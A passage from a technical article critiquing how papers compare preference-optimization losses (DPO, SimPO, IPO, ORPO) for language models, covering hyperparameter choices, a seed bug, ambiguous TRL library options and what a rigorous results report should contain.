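According to the paper, each variant used its published default settings, but SimPO ran with a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5. The main experiments in the SimPO paper used a beta of 2 or 2.5. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best beta was between 0.5 and 2 on instructions and summaries, and 20 when they trained Qwen2.5 on math, the same model family and subject as in the paper's comparison.

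With the study's low beta, the weight on a pair barely falls as the model improves on that pair. Suppose the preferred and dispreferred responses start with equal average log-probabilities, and training puts the preferred one ahead by one nat per token, a large change. With beta at 2 and the margin at 1, the weight falls from 0.73 to 0.27, but with the study's settings it falls only from 0.62 to 0.60. Rafailov and colleagues' model degenerated when every pair had the same weight, so SimPO's poor result at 1.5B may be due more to this setting than to the loss.

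At 7B, though, SimPO came first with the same settings. These runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The paper attributes the reversal to model size rather than to LoRA, because LoRA and full training gave similar results at 3B. It had no full training run at 7B to confirm this.

SimPO's win also depends on the answer-matching rule. Strict matching requires the expected format, while flexible matching searches the whole response for the number.

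| Method at 7B | Strict accuracy (%) | Flexible accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

Under flexible matching, DPO ranks first and SimPO fourth. The effect was even larger at 3B, where DPO raised strict accuracy from 10.7% to 16.5% in the original run but lowered flexible accuracy from 62.9% to 42.9%.

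The differences also did not carry over to other tasks. At 1.5B parameters, the scores of five methods, including online reinforcement learning, spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on the harder MATH problems.

### Seeds that changed nothing

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports a bug that may be its most useful finding. DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds. The training code had never passed the seed to PyTorch's `DistributedSampler`, which shuffles the data and uses seed 0 by default. Every run therefore used the same examples in the same order and produced the same model.

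Once the seeds worked, DPO averaged 49.1% and SimPO fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. At 3B, two DPO seeds scored 16.5% and 12.4%. The paper gives their standard deviation as 2.0 points, but the usual formula for a sample gives 2.8. Readers can make that correction because the paper lists the individual scores.

According to an appendix to the comparison of 20 variants, 12 of them had identical final losses across all five seeds, which points to the same bug. But the accuracy of every variant varied between seeds. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear how many of the 100 runs were independent.

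### An equal search budget

Equal tuning budgets are a compromise between tuning every method fully and fixing every setting. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) tested each of 17 algorithms with three values for each of three hyperparameters. With more than 3,500 training runs, it is one of the largest comparisons of its kind. It used 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on Reddit summarization and Anthropic's dialogue data.

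A Gemma 7B judge compared each trained model with the SFT model on 200 prompts. DPO won 69% of comparisons on both summaries and dialogue. IPO also won 69% on summaries but only 51% on dialogue, so a paper that tested only one task could have reported either a tie between the two losses or an 18-point gap.

The judge can't distinguish methods with similar win rates. Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If its mistakes are random, a true difference of 10 points between two win rates shows up as only 4 points, while the sampling error on 200 prompts is about 3 points for each win rate.

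Trying the same number of settings for each algorithm doesn't mean they are all equally well tuned. Most algorithms did best at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the lowest value searched, so many of the best settings may lie outside the search range.

The results also don't transfer directly to offline DPO, because this version collected new preferences during training. Its best "beta" was zero for both summary experiments. In the usual formula, a beta of zero makes the DPO loss constant, so the model would learn nothing. The parameter must have meant something else here, so the value can't be reused in a library that follows the usual formula.

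### One name for several losses

"ORPO" meant a preference term alone in one of these comparisons and a preference term plus an SFT term in the other. Library options cause the same confusion. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, has an option called `label_smoothing` whose meaning depends on the loss and the version:

- In an early version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, conservative DPO was a separate loss called `cdpo`, and the option set its flip probability.
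- A later version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* made the option sufficient to select conservative DPO. If the user also chose the `robust` loss, the option gave robust DPO instead.
- The August 2026 version, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, connects the option to robust DPO and to EXO, a loss based on reverse KL divergence. For EXO the recommended value is 0.001, compared with 0.1 for robust DPO. Conservative DPO no longer appears.

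If a paper reports only "label smoothing of 0.1 in TRL", its loss could therefore be one that pulls the gap back towards 22 nats or one that never stops widening it. Anyone who sets the option with the default loss should read the source code of the installed version. The option is also easy to confuse with a separate one, `label_smoothing_factor`.

Beta also means different things in different losses. It multiplies the gap in the default loss, is the reciprocal of the margin in the hinge loss, and sets the target in IPO. For IPO, TRL averages log-probabilities over tokens, while Gorbatovski and colleagues summed them. Copying their best beta of 0.001 into TRL would change the target from 500 nats per response to 500 nats per token.

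Hugging Face credits the `sigmoid_norm` loss to SimPO because the loss divides by response length. But the documented options don't include SimPO's margin. `sigmoid_norm` also accepts a choice of divergence from the reference model, which suggests that it keeps the reference model that SimPO drops. Researchers should check the formula before reporting results with this option as SimPO.

### Defaults that act as tricks

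Some defaults change training without appearing in the formula. TRL cuts each sequence to 1,024 tokens and keeps the start, so a longer response loses its ending, including the token that marks its end. For these responses, the cut has much the same effect as Llama 3's mask on end tokens. The default of three epochs also matters, because some runs that Rafailov and colleagues studied peaked within the first quarter of an epoch.

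The option for updating the reference model is attributed to TR-DPO, but by default it combines that paper's soft and hard updates. Every 512 steps, it replaces the reference with a mixture of 60% policy and 40% old reference. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs, so one epoch with batches of 128 takes 478 steps. A team that turned on the option and trained for one such epoch would never update the reference, but could truthfully report using TR-DPO with default settings.

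TRL records the log-probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses by default, so researchers who train with it can usually plot them without extra work. Hugging Face warns that DPO typically widens the margin by suppressing dispreferred responses rather than by making preferred ones more likely.

### What a report should contain

A reader needs enough information to reconstruct the loss and to judge where a gain came from:

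- The full loss as the code ran it, with every coefficient. The formula should show whether log-probabilities are sums or averages, which tokens the loss ignores, and where any clip applies. The library version belongs here too.
- The starting model, the reference model and any schedule for updating the reference.
- The search for each method, including DPO: which values the team tried, how many runs it made, which metric chose the winner, and whether the best value lay at the edge of the range.
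- Results with each trick removed, and results for DPO with the same tricks added. A recipe with an SFT term also needs a run of SFT alone on the same preferred responses.
- Log-probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses on held-out pairs, in nats from the starting model, for every method in the main table.
- The score for each seed, plus evidence that the seeds changed the training. Identical scores to two decimals are a warning.
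- The rule that decided when training stopped, and scores from at least one later checkpoint.

Most of this takes little compute for a small model. The 100 runs of DPO variants at 1.5B parameters took about 30 GPU-hours. For a large model, a team can run the ablations at a smaller size and repeat only the decisive comparison at full size. SimPO's reversal shows why that repeat is necessary.

To see the difference this makes, imagine a paper that introduced ORPO using the 1.5B results above. It might claim:

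> Our preference loss improves math reasoning by 4.1 points over DPO (p = 0.013).

The numbers are correct, but the sentence credits the preference loss with a gain that the experiment can't assign to it. A better version would be:

> On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 53.9% with our preference term plus an SFT term, and 49.8% with DPO (five seeds each; 95% interval for the difference, 1.3 to 6.9 points). We tuned neither method. SFT alone on the dataset's solutions scored 54.4%. We did not test our preference term without the SFT term, or DPO with it, so we cannot say which term caused the gain. We did not measure the likelihood of preferred responses.

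The second version shows which experiments are missing. Adding the SFT term to DPO would show whether DPO can match the recipe, and running SFT alone on the same preferred responses would show whether the recipe needs a preference loss.
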